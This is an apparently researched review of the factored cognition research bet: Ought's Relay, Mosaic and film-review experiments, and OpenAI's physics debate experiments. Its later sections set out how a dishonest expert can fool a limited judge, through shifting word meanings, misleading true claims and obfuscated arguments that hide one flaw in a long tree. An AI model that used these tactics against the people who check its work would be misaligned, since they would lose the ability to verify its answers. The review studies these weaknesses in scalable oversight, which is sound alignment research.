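# What decomposition experiments imply for the factored cognition research bet

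## The factored cognition bet and what an experiment could show about it

Factored cognition is a way of doing a complex cognitive task by splitting it into small subtasks, each of which a worker (a person or a computer model) can solve with little knowledge of the whole. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that complex cognitive tasks in general can be done well this way. In the late 2010s, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, built a research programme on this hypothesis. This was a bet because nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. Between 2018 and 2020 they tested it with human workers and got mixed results.

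Much of that work took place at Ought, a small non-profit whose founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had been a researcher at Stanford. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 for the new organization because it considered the planned research relevant to alignment. Ought's later guide, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks".

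Suppose someone wants to know whether a town spent more on roads or on schools over the past ten years, and the only records are ten annual budgets of 200 pages each. One worker takes the question and asks two subquestions: how much did the town spend on roads, and how much on schools? Each subquestion goes to a new worker, who asks ten more, one per budget. Twenty other workers each look up one figure in one budget. The two workers above them add up ten figures each, and the worker at the top compares the two sums. This decomposition tree has three levels and 23 workers. No worker reads more than one budget, and the one who looks up road spending for the fourth year does not need to know that the original question also involves schools. The questions contain a reference to a budget, which Ought called a pointer, instead of its 200 pages of text.

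Adding up budgets is easy to split, and few people would doubt that a tree can do it. Tasks where a person normally learns along the way are more doubtful. A student who solves a hard exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already done many easier ones, and has picked up concepts and hunches that would be hard to put into words. If no worker may spend more than 15 minutes on the exercise, the tree has to replace all of that learning with written questions and answers, and it is not obvious how. Ought chose textbook exercises as one of its challenge problems for this reason.

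In one narrow sense, a tree can do anything a computer can. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used questions and answers to build an interpreter for the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. According to Ought's update on the second half of 2018, people worked through two small expressions by hand, and the software could then evaluate every later expression by reusing their recorded steps. So when a tree fails at a problem that has a solution procedure, the tree could have run the procedure, but the workers could not come up with it in short, separate stints.

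### Why alignment researchers wanted it

The research programme started from a problem with training. Many goals are hard to write down, and a system that learns to score well on an easier substitute may do badly at the goal itself. People can demonstrate the task or judge the results instead, but only if the task is simple enough for them to evaluate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method that builds the training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier subproblems. In the paper's tests on algorithmic tasks, the method learned complex behaviour efficiently. These results are encouraging about the training, but they provide little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to split well.

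The method uses short stretches of human judgment. A laboratory can record thousands of people thinking for ten minutes each and have other people check the records, but it cannot do this with ten years of thinking. If long thought could be assembled from ten-minute pieces, a developer could train a very capable system using only pieces that people can inspect.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a person H answers a question with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, the developer trains M to imitate Amp(M), which gives a better M, and then repeats the process with the better model.

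Ajeya Cotra's 2018 explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to guide a slow search through possible moves, then trained the network to predict directly which moves the search would choose. The next search then started from a better network. In iterated amplification, a person working with many copies of the model replaces the search. In Cotra's example, a personal assistant gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the client's budget, then combines the results into better decisions than an unaided person would make.

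The group that the model imitates grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. If the person can consult two copies of the model, and the first model is useless, then after one round the model imitates one person working alone. After two rounds it imitates a person with two such assistants, or three people, and after n rounds it imitates 2^n − 1 people. Ten rounds correspond to about a thousand people and thirty rounds to about a billion. No one has to hire these people, because at every stage the trained model stands in for the whole tree of assistants below it. This makes the large assumption that each round of training copies the group faithfully.

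HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised form of the process when it continues without end. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) defines it by supposing that a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. This only works if the questions get smaller on the way down. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. In a working example sketched by a commenter on the post, Hugh cannot prove a conjecture but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for those. The copy who receives A splits it again, and this continues until a copy receives a statement he can prove directly.

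Another reader asked Christiano what such a tree could do with ten levels, if each person had one day to think and could send ten questions to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or roughly three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that one day is not enough even to get fluent in calculus. Much of the later argument depends on this disagreement. People who agree with the reader think that understanding has to build up inside one head, so three million years of labour in one-day pieces does not persuade them. Christiano's side thinks that enough written notes and subquestions can substitute for that understanding.

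### Producing answers, judging answers, and what the bet needs

An experiment on decomposition needs a context limit, a cap on what a worker may see or how long the worker may think. Without one, a clever participant would read everything and solve the problem alone, and the experimenter would learn nothing about splitting it. Ought's software included both kinds of cap, with a time budget that workers could divide among their subquestions and a limit on the number of characters going in and out of each node.

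The budget tree is a case of factored generation, because the workers split up the task of producing an answer. Factored evaluation splits up the task of judging an answer someone else produced. Suppose one expert reports that the town spent more on roads, another reports that it spent more on schools, and the judge may read only a few hundred characters. The judge asks each expert for totals and finds that they disagree about roads. The judge then asks about single years, finds that they disagree about one year, and looks up that figure. The judge needs to follow only one path through the 23-node tree.

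In Ought's version, one expert is honest and the other tries to get the judge to accept a bad answer. The malicious expert may also give bad answers to the judge's subquestions, and the experimenters run the same contest on those subquestions. If the judge accepts a bad answer to the top-level question, the scheme has failed. The artificial reading limit stands in for a future in which the expert is an AI system that knows things it could not explain to one person in a reasonable time. In the good case, a model in training behaves like an expert paid according to some measure, so the developer needs a measure that rewards honest work.

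The bet therefore rests on at least three claims, and they can come apart.

The ability claim is that a large enough tree can do the task at all. Cotra's explainer lists a strong form of it among the conditions that iterated amplification seems to need. The strong form is that anyone above some threshold of general competence who can delegate to similarly capable assistants, with unlimited memory and time, can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and that some human experts are already above the threshold. This very large claim is partly about finding decompositions. A mathematician who already knew the solution to the textbook exercise might be able to write down a good decomposition that a tree of people who did not know the solution would never find. HCH has to find its decompositions without that mathematician's help.

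The competitiveness claim is that the tree can do the task without taking too much time or money. If systems built on decomposition are much slower or weaker than others, developers will have strong reasons to build the others. Ought found that a reading question which took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group factored it. That is a poor guide to competitiveness, because the plan was always to replace the tree of people with a trained model. Cotra expected such a model to cost about as much to run as any other, but left the cost of training it as an open question. Christiano did not know whether systems of this kind would be as capable as the learning methods underneath them. He guessed that a system trained to maximise a person's evaluation probably could be, but that one trained to predict what a person would say probably could not.

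The supervision claim is that a judge with limited time and knowledge can use the tree to tell good work from bad. It might hold where the ability claim fails, just as a reader can check a proof they couldn't have found. It might also fail where the ability claim holds, because a tree of honest workers could solve a problem and still have no defence against one expert trying to mislead it.

Iterated amplification also needs the training step to copy a well-behaved group without introducing new aims. Cotra listed this as a separate condition and noted that Ought was gathering evidence about the others. How well a group of volunteers performs is not evidence about whether training meets this condition.

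### What a failed attempt can show

The factored cognition hypothesis is that every task has a workable decomposition. Refuting it would require a task for which no decomposition works. If ten people work on a task for an hour and fail, the experiment shows only that they did not find and carry out a good decomposition in that time with that software. A success is far more informative about that task, because it provides an example of a decomposition that works.

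Even if suitable decompositions exist, the research programme depends on trained people or models finding them reliably. Failed attempts are evidence that people or models can't do this, and the evidence is stronger when the attempts are more competent. If failures could never count against the hypothesis, the experiments would not test it.

For supervision, nearly the opposite is true. The claim is that the judge will withstand whatever a malicious expert tries, so one trick that reliably fools the judge is strong evidence against that particular scheme, although someone may repair it later. A run in which the judge was not fooled is weaker evidence that the scheme works, since a better liar might have succeeded.

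Ought called its first experiments exploratory and wrote that they were not meant to give substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Their purpose was to improve the software, the strategies and the choice of questions, so that later experiments could give such evidence.

The choice of hard tasks supports the same conclusion. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who created the Alignment Newsletter, discussed it in a comment on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020). Rafael Harth had asked whether iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever show a group of people with limited time, who had not read the book, solving its hardest exercise. Shah agreed that it might, and did not expect a small group to solve the exercise without additional tricks. Shah thought Ought talked about such difficult tasks because it had historically looked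 for tests whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than tests whose failure would imply that factored cognition does not work. He also doubted that Ought expected a small group to succeed unaided, since from early on it had discussed ways to get larger trees, such as storing and reusing earlier work or automating part of the decomposition.

That is a defensible way to choose experiments, but it has a price, which some arithmetic makes visible. The numbers that follow are illustrative and nobody measured them. Say that a reader gives the hypothesis a probability of 40% before a hard test. The reader thinks that the test would fail with probability 0.9 even if the hypothesis were true, because the task is so hard and the group so small, and with probability 0.99 if it were false. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives:

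(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.99) = 0.360 / 0.954 ≈ 0.38

The failure lowered the reader's confidence from 40% to about 38%. A success would have raised it to 0.040 / 0.046, or about 87%. The failure changed so little because the reader had already given success less than a 5% chance.

A second reader also starts at 40% and agrees that a false hypothesis would lead to failure 99% of the time, but thought the test was fair and expected a true hypothesis to fail it only half the time. After the same failure, this reader's estimate falls to 0.200 / 0.794, or about 25%. The first reader would need seven independent failures to fall that far. Seven failures with the same software and the same sort of untrained volunteers are not independent, because one shared defect could explain them all.

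Both readers calculated correctly, and they agree about what happened in the experiment. They differ on how often a true hypothesis would have failed that test, which depends on the size of the tree, the quality of the tools and the skill of the workers. This estimate is most useful when made before the experiment, because a reader who settles on 0.9 only after hearing of the failure can keep almost any belief.

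## Experiments with human workers, 2018 to 2020

Between September 2018 and January 2020, Ought tried several different set-ups. Programmers took turns working on a single problem in a game called Relay. Groups answered reading questions through decomposition trees in a web app called Mosaic, and from March 2019 they used the same sort of tree to choose between two experts' rival answers. In the last experiment, judges checked short written arguments about film reviews, with each judge seeing one step at a time. Only the film-review experiment had a baseline.

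### Relay

Buck Shlegeris had the original idea for Relay, and Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing a program. In a simple one, the solver counts the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem along with a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes that player had to stop, and a second player who had seen none of the work took over the notes and code. The chain ended when somebody computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

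Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote up the experiment in July 2020. By their count, 103 programmers volunteered and started 40 problems, of which 25 had chains of more than five people. The players worked for 48 hours in all and solved four problems. Ought's earlier tally, from the end of 2018, was 98 people who signed up and made 281 attempts, for a total of about 47 hours.

Each problem got little work, which helps explain the low score of four out of 40. The players took 281 turns across the 40 problems, an average of seven turns, or about 70 minutes, per problem. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and the organisers expected the relay to be substantially slower. Many chains therefore stopped when success was still unlikely.

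The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built quickly on one another's work and got the right answer. On A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen attempts led to an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counts as unsolved. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. Their program recorded which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player stopped, and it probably contributed to the failure. A lone programmer could easily have made the same mistake but could then have spent an hour looking for it, whereas each player in the relay had ten minutes to understand a large program and find the bug.

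One player later described starting a turn with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. The player made the most progress when the notes did contain a clear next step. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Factored cognition requires self-contained subtasks like this one. The players also invented useful conventions, such as labels in square brackets and strikethroughs to show newcomers which notes to skip.

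But Relay's rules did not require players to create self-contained subtasks. Ought left this requirement out on purpose, to see what strategies people would come up with on their own. Players worked in sequence, and each saw the whole problem and everything earlier players had left. Workers in a decomposition tree don't have to do the catching up that took so much of the time in Relay, but they also can't see the whole problem, which makes it harder to find a bug. Relay's low score is therefore weak evidence about how a tree of isolated subtasks would have done, and it isn't even clear whether the tree would have done better or worse.

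Ought noted that some players could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so it is hard to attribute a failure to splitting up the work. New players also tended to rush to the answer, and needed several attempts to get used to leaving the work in a better state for the next person. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler problems, and Ought did not take the experiment further.

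### Question trees in Mosaic

Mosaic did enforce the tree structure. Each participant saw a single node, with its question and any answers to its subquestions, and could answer the question or ask subquestions. In November and December 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. All but the last session had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per node.

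The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, since a session lasted an hour and a factored question took at least that long. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that these participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question, but it changed the design before anyone could check that forecast. Ought also doubted that the sessions had reached the central difficulty of factored cognition. This seems right, since the answer to an SAT reading question is mostly in the passage, and nobody has to learn a new field to find it.

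After these sessions, Ought came to prefer limits on text, for example at most 400 characters in and out of each node, because the 90-second limit had made people frantic. It also introduced oracles, participants with unlimited time and full background information. An oracle directly answered any subquestion that a tree could obviously handle, which left the doubtful ones to the other participants. Oracles saved a great deal of labour, but they made successes weaker evidence. If an oracle answered half of the subquestions, a correct final answer proves that the tree works only if the experimenters were right that a tree could have handled that half.

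In March 2019 Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation. In Ought's example, a participant doing factored generation had to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant doing factored evaluation had to decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the question about nouns. Ought gave four reasons for the change.

If experts, whether people or trained models, can already produce good answers, a developer can use those answers and does not need to rebuild the same ability out of small pieces. The developer still lacks a way to tell which answers are good. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving one can take an evening.

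The third reason came from the experiments, which showed that breaking up any interestingly complex task required an extremely large tree. Ought could reduce the labour by having oracles answer whole branches, so that participants only worked through the most difficult ones. An adversary who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails would be good at picking those branches. But a game with well-informed experts and an adversary is very close to factored evaluation.

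The last reason concerns training. A tree that produces answers gives a model examples to imitate. A model that can't imitate them perfectly will make some errors, and the examples don't show which errors are worse. Comparisons between answers do show this, so a developer can turn the output of a tree that compares answers into a reward.

Three of these reasons are about usefulness and would hold even if factored generation had gone well. The one about size is the closest to a negative result from the early work. It shows that factored generation takes a lot of work, but leaves open whether a large enough tree would have succeeded. The change also moved the research from the bet's ability claim to its supervision claim. When an expert who has read the text supplies the answer, a judge's success is evidence about the supervision claim. It does not show that a tree of people without such an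 expert could have found the answer, as the ability claim requires.

In the new game, the judge had to say, for instance, what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters of the review, much less than its full length. The honest expert and the malicious one had both read the whole review and offered different answers. Neither could lie about what the review contained or where a quotation appeared in it. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing.

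Each of those questions went to a different judge, and so on down the tree until a judge felt able to choose without asking anything. Suppose the malicious expert claims that the reviewer disliked the album, and quotes the words "a tired mess" from the review. The honest expert replies that these words describe the band's previous record. The judge asks what the words refer to, a new judge receives both answers, and the sentence just before the quotation shows which is right. This is an easy case, and the malicious expert could mislead judges much more easily if the reviewer were ironic for two pages.

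By October 2019, more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week, so one week of this game used about three times as much labour as the whole of Relay. But the trees still got too big. In one extreme case that Ought described, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions over more than two months, and no judge ever chose an answer to the top-level question. Because that tree was never finished, it can't be counted as a right or wrong verdict and is evidence only of how much time and labour the game can take.

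The rule of six questions does little to prevent this. If every judge asks six, the first three levels below the top contain 6, 36 and 216 questions. Ought's solution was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path down the tree and each concedes the other's answers everywhere else. Three levels then need three questions instead of 258, but much more depends on the experts' choice of path. If the honest expert concedes a branch that contains the other side's real mistake, no judge will see that mistake.

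The finding that bears most on the bet is Ought's conclusion that "good strategies don't emerge organically". Ought had expected that, with clear rules and regular feedback, good ways of asking questions would develop as more people tried to win. Many of the participants' methods were so specific to the rules of the game and to Pitchfork reviews that they would have been of little use for other questions. Ought's own employees also struggled to find good strategies, and decided that the work needed a few people who could concentrate on it, preferably with some background in probability and logic.

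The participants and staff did propose several methods. One was to split each expert's answer into separate claims and demand evidence for each. Another was to have the experts state how likely they thought each answer was and which parts of it might be misleading. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always begin by asking the experts for a procedure for deciding between the two answers, and then follow it. Saunders also suggested having the experts write out a complete argument in advance, with supporting points arranged in levels, and then checking the arguments. Ought considered none of these sufficient on its own.

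Dozens of motivated people tried for months without finding a decomposition method that Ought trusted. This counts against the bet more than the slow trees do, because a programme built on factored cognition needs people or models who can find good decompositions. The evidence is still limited, because most of the participants worked on the problem intermittently. The game also rewarded them for winning at album reviews, which gave them no particular reason to look for a general method.

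Ought did not publish a figure for how often the judges chose the honest answer. It wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably with these texts. It also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread things, and that one such mistake could let a malicious expert win, so it planned to give the same subtask to several people and have them vote.

The lack of figures was partly deliberate. Stuhlmüller explained in a forum comment that the experiments so far had been meant to get feedback on the set-up, and that they had changed a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and run one version on a large scale. He may well have been right, since a precise measurement of a bad design is of little use. But as a result, about a year of work with Mosaic gave outsiders almost no evidence apart from Ought's own impressions.

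### Claim trees about film reviews

For the next stage, Ought decided to have its employees design the strategies and to start with very small trees. People still had to play all the roles. Ought had run some trials with GPT-2, an early language model, but thought the models of 2019 could not reason about open-ended questions.

The result was Ought's January 2020 report *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing several subclaims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals to each step using only quotations from it.

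A judge saw one step at a time. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given that evidence. In debate, the judge usually sees the entire exchange before choosing a winner.

One of the trees was about a film that China had banned. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world in spite of the ban. It had four subclaims:

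- The reviewer emphasises what the film has to say politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This makes five steps. In four of them, judges compare a subclaim with quotations from the review. In the other, they consider whether the four subclaims together establish the main claim.

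The main claim is false. The reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spreading, and the political statement had nothing to do with it. A careful reader can find the gap in the argument without the review, because none of the subclaims links the reviewer's excitement to the politics, but the judges overlooked it. The second expert could have explained the problem in a sentence, but was only allowed to quote the review, which says nothing about the gap.

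Ought rejected a tree's main claim if even one step was invalid. At least four people judged each step, and Ought took a set percentile of their estimates. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40% is 17.5%. The step counted as valid if that percentile was above a threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Participants saw one of three versions of a tree: only the claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations for and against it (depth 1), or the full version with subclaims (depth 2). Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that participants accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. Ought cared most about precision because it considered accepting a false claim worse than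 rejecting a true one.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, the number that Ought originally built.)

At depth 0, where participants had no evidence, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and participants who had to choose between true and false were right on 20 of 51 claims. Any success the judges had at greater depths therefore came from the arguments and quotations rather than guessing.

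It is harder to say how much they achieved, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the pair of settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. This can produce misleading figures. At depth 0, participants knew nothing about the review, yet their precision was 1.00 because the chosen settings accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true.

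The depth-2 result rests on eleven accepted claims, ten of them true. Picking eleven of the 49 trees at random would yield ten or more true claims less than once in 500 tries. That overstates the evidence because Ought tried many settings before choosing these, but a cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. Using the 25th percentile throughout, nine of the 25 trees with false claims have a step that the judges rated below 25%, compared with only one of the 24 trees with true claims. The judges probably had some ability to tell true claims from false ones.

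Much of the effect disappears with other settings. In Ought's three examples for depth 2, accuracy was 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%. An accuracy of 0.55 is no better than that of participants who had seen no evidence, and a rule that rejected every claim would have scored 0.51.

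The 0.69 came from using the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight people judging each step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate. An average depth-2 tree drew about 32 judgments, so a single very sceptical judge could cause the whole tree to be rejected. These settings rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Milder settings worked badly because estimates for the same step varied widely, and most of the average estimates were above 50% even for claims that the experts considered false. Ought had expected to use several judges per step to smooth out occasional mistakes, but found that the judges usually disagreed.

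The comparison between depths matters most for factored cognition. The judges were right about 33 of 51 trees at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought did not show that depth 2 was better, even though depth-2 judges who assessed a main claim had the advantage of seeing up to 600 characters of subclaims and rebuttals, compared with at most 400 for depth-1 judges.

Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would one day be reliable for a much larger range of claims. Weakest-link scoring makes this difficult, as a rough calculation shows. The depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, and 42% of the true claims passed. If every step of a good argument had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would be about 81%. A depth-5 tree that branched at the same rate would have about 150 steps, and at 81% per step almost no true claims would pass. For 42% to pass, each step would have to pass more than 99%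 of the time. That might happen if steps became much easier as they got smaller, which is roughly the hypothesis behind factored cognition, but two-level trees are too shallow to test it.

Some features of the design may have made the method look more accurate than it was. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Each wrote both the claim and the argument for it, and was instructed to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. They may also have argued less skilfully for false claims than for true ones, which would have made the judges' task easier than it would be against a determined liar. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who reported that it had affected them. The method may also have looked less accurate than it was because some claims turned out to be less clearly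 true or false than their labels, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It blamed a mixture of complicated steps, indirect evidence and mistakes in the trees, and expected larger trees and better instructions to help. A commenter on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, the forum post announcing the report, did not find the results very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought's project page lists no later publication on human participants. The next entries, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for programs built from language models.

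## Debate experiments and the problem of obfuscated arguments

While Ought ran its contests over album and film reviews, a team at OpenAI tested a related method, debate, on harder questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In it, two experts argue for rival answers before a judge who knows less than they do. As in Ought's game, one expert is honest and the other defends a worse answer.

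Beth Barnes and Christiano worked on these experiments from the second half of 2019 and reported on them twice in 2020. They were looking for debate rules under which the honest debater wins. If a layperson can't reward a physicist in a way that brings out correct answers, a developer will probably have the same trouble with a model that knows more physics than any person.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

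At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team showed the transcripts to workers hired through the website Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that the debates still failed to work reliably with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

The team had planned to measure whether debate made judges more accurate than a single explanation did, but instead set a fixed target of judges choosing the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In the theory of debate, the honest side has a built-in advantage, which an improvement of a few points over a baseline would not have shown.

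The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts in a glass of water. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. In a later round, judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics questions came closer to the central difficulty of factored cognition than Ought's SAT passages had, because the judge had to follow reasoning about new and confusing concepts.

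In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or repeated the most persuasive part of their case. The team therefore introduced a structure much like a decomposition tree. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, and the other debater raised objections. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

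The new structure exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch.

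The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement, so the copy does not know how the debate went on. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where the debater claims five instead of four, and then to the primes "between 5 and 10", where the debater claims two instead of one. The debater has counted 5 twice, once in each half of the range. If a copy answers that "between" excludes 5, only 7 is left and the claim is false, but if it answers that 5 is included, the two halves overlap and the total is wrong. Nobody can copy a human debater, so in practice a debater who got an unexpected answer could rewind the debate to the earlier round and replay it.

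Some dishonest debaters also made claims that were all true but gave a misleading impression, so the team let the honest debater argue about whether the claims supported the conclusion. Others kept returning to the same question, so the team began deducting points for choosing the next topic. The team also needed a new way to score probabilities, because a rule that counts only wins would reward overconfidence. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the overconfident debater looks better 98 times out of 100.

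### A flaw that nobody can find

One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes found it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue for the wrong answer. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake in it.

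*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the general case. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are flawed. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are, and the argument is too long for them to find one by checking steps at random.

It is surprisingly easy to construct one in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and offers two subclaims:

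1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

Exactly one of these subclaims is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. But nobody can tell which subclaim to attack without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each subclaim in the same way, with a new statement that has an even chance of being true. The number of subclaims doubles at each level, so after ten levels there are 1,024, only one of which is false. A judge who follows a single path at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

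The same thing happens with prime factors. RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, without finding either factor. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They found no such warning sign in the physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

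A judge is unlikely to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and each is 99% likely to be sound. If the flaws are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are sound is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the debater put exactly one flaw in an unknown place, that probability is zero, although each step is still 99% likely to be sound. In both cases, a judge who checks one random step will almost always find nothing wrong with it, so the check provides little evidence that the whole argument is sound.

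Honest arguments about difficult questions can also be long, so the judge can't simply distrust long arguments. Two honest argument trees from the physics debates had about 20 to 30 nodes each, with most of the branches still unopened. A dishonest opponent can say of such a tree, "There is a mistake in here somewhere, but I can't tell where", and an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to say the same. Rules that favour an argument when nobody can locate a mistake in it let the dishonest debater win with an obfuscated one, while rules that favour the debater who claims there is a mistake prevent an honest expert from winning with any long argument that needs all its steps.

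Obfuscated arguments are a problem for any method that judges a conclusion by following one branch, including the version of Ought's game in which the experts agreed on a single path, because an honest expert can choose the right path only if they know where the other side's mistake is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

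The finding counts against the supervision claim in a way that the failures in Relay do not. A failed relay might be due to inexperienced programmers, ten-minute turns or the lack of self-contained subtasks. An obfuscated argument is a specific way to fool the judge, and more skilful debaters would not obviously help, since skill helps the dishonest side too. It can also work even if the factored cognition hypothesis is true. A tree of small, checkable steps may lead to the right answer, but the judge may be unable to tell it from a tree that leads to the wrong one without examining both in full. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, iterated amplification has the same weakness, because the model may split a question into subquestions that it can't answer, and this looks like a good decomposition from the top level.

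The argument that this can happen is much stronger than the evidence for how often it does. Barnes and Christiano published no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in them.

### Two protocols with proofs

The original case for debate included a theorem that a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this result to an even larger class. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the honest debater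 can't find.

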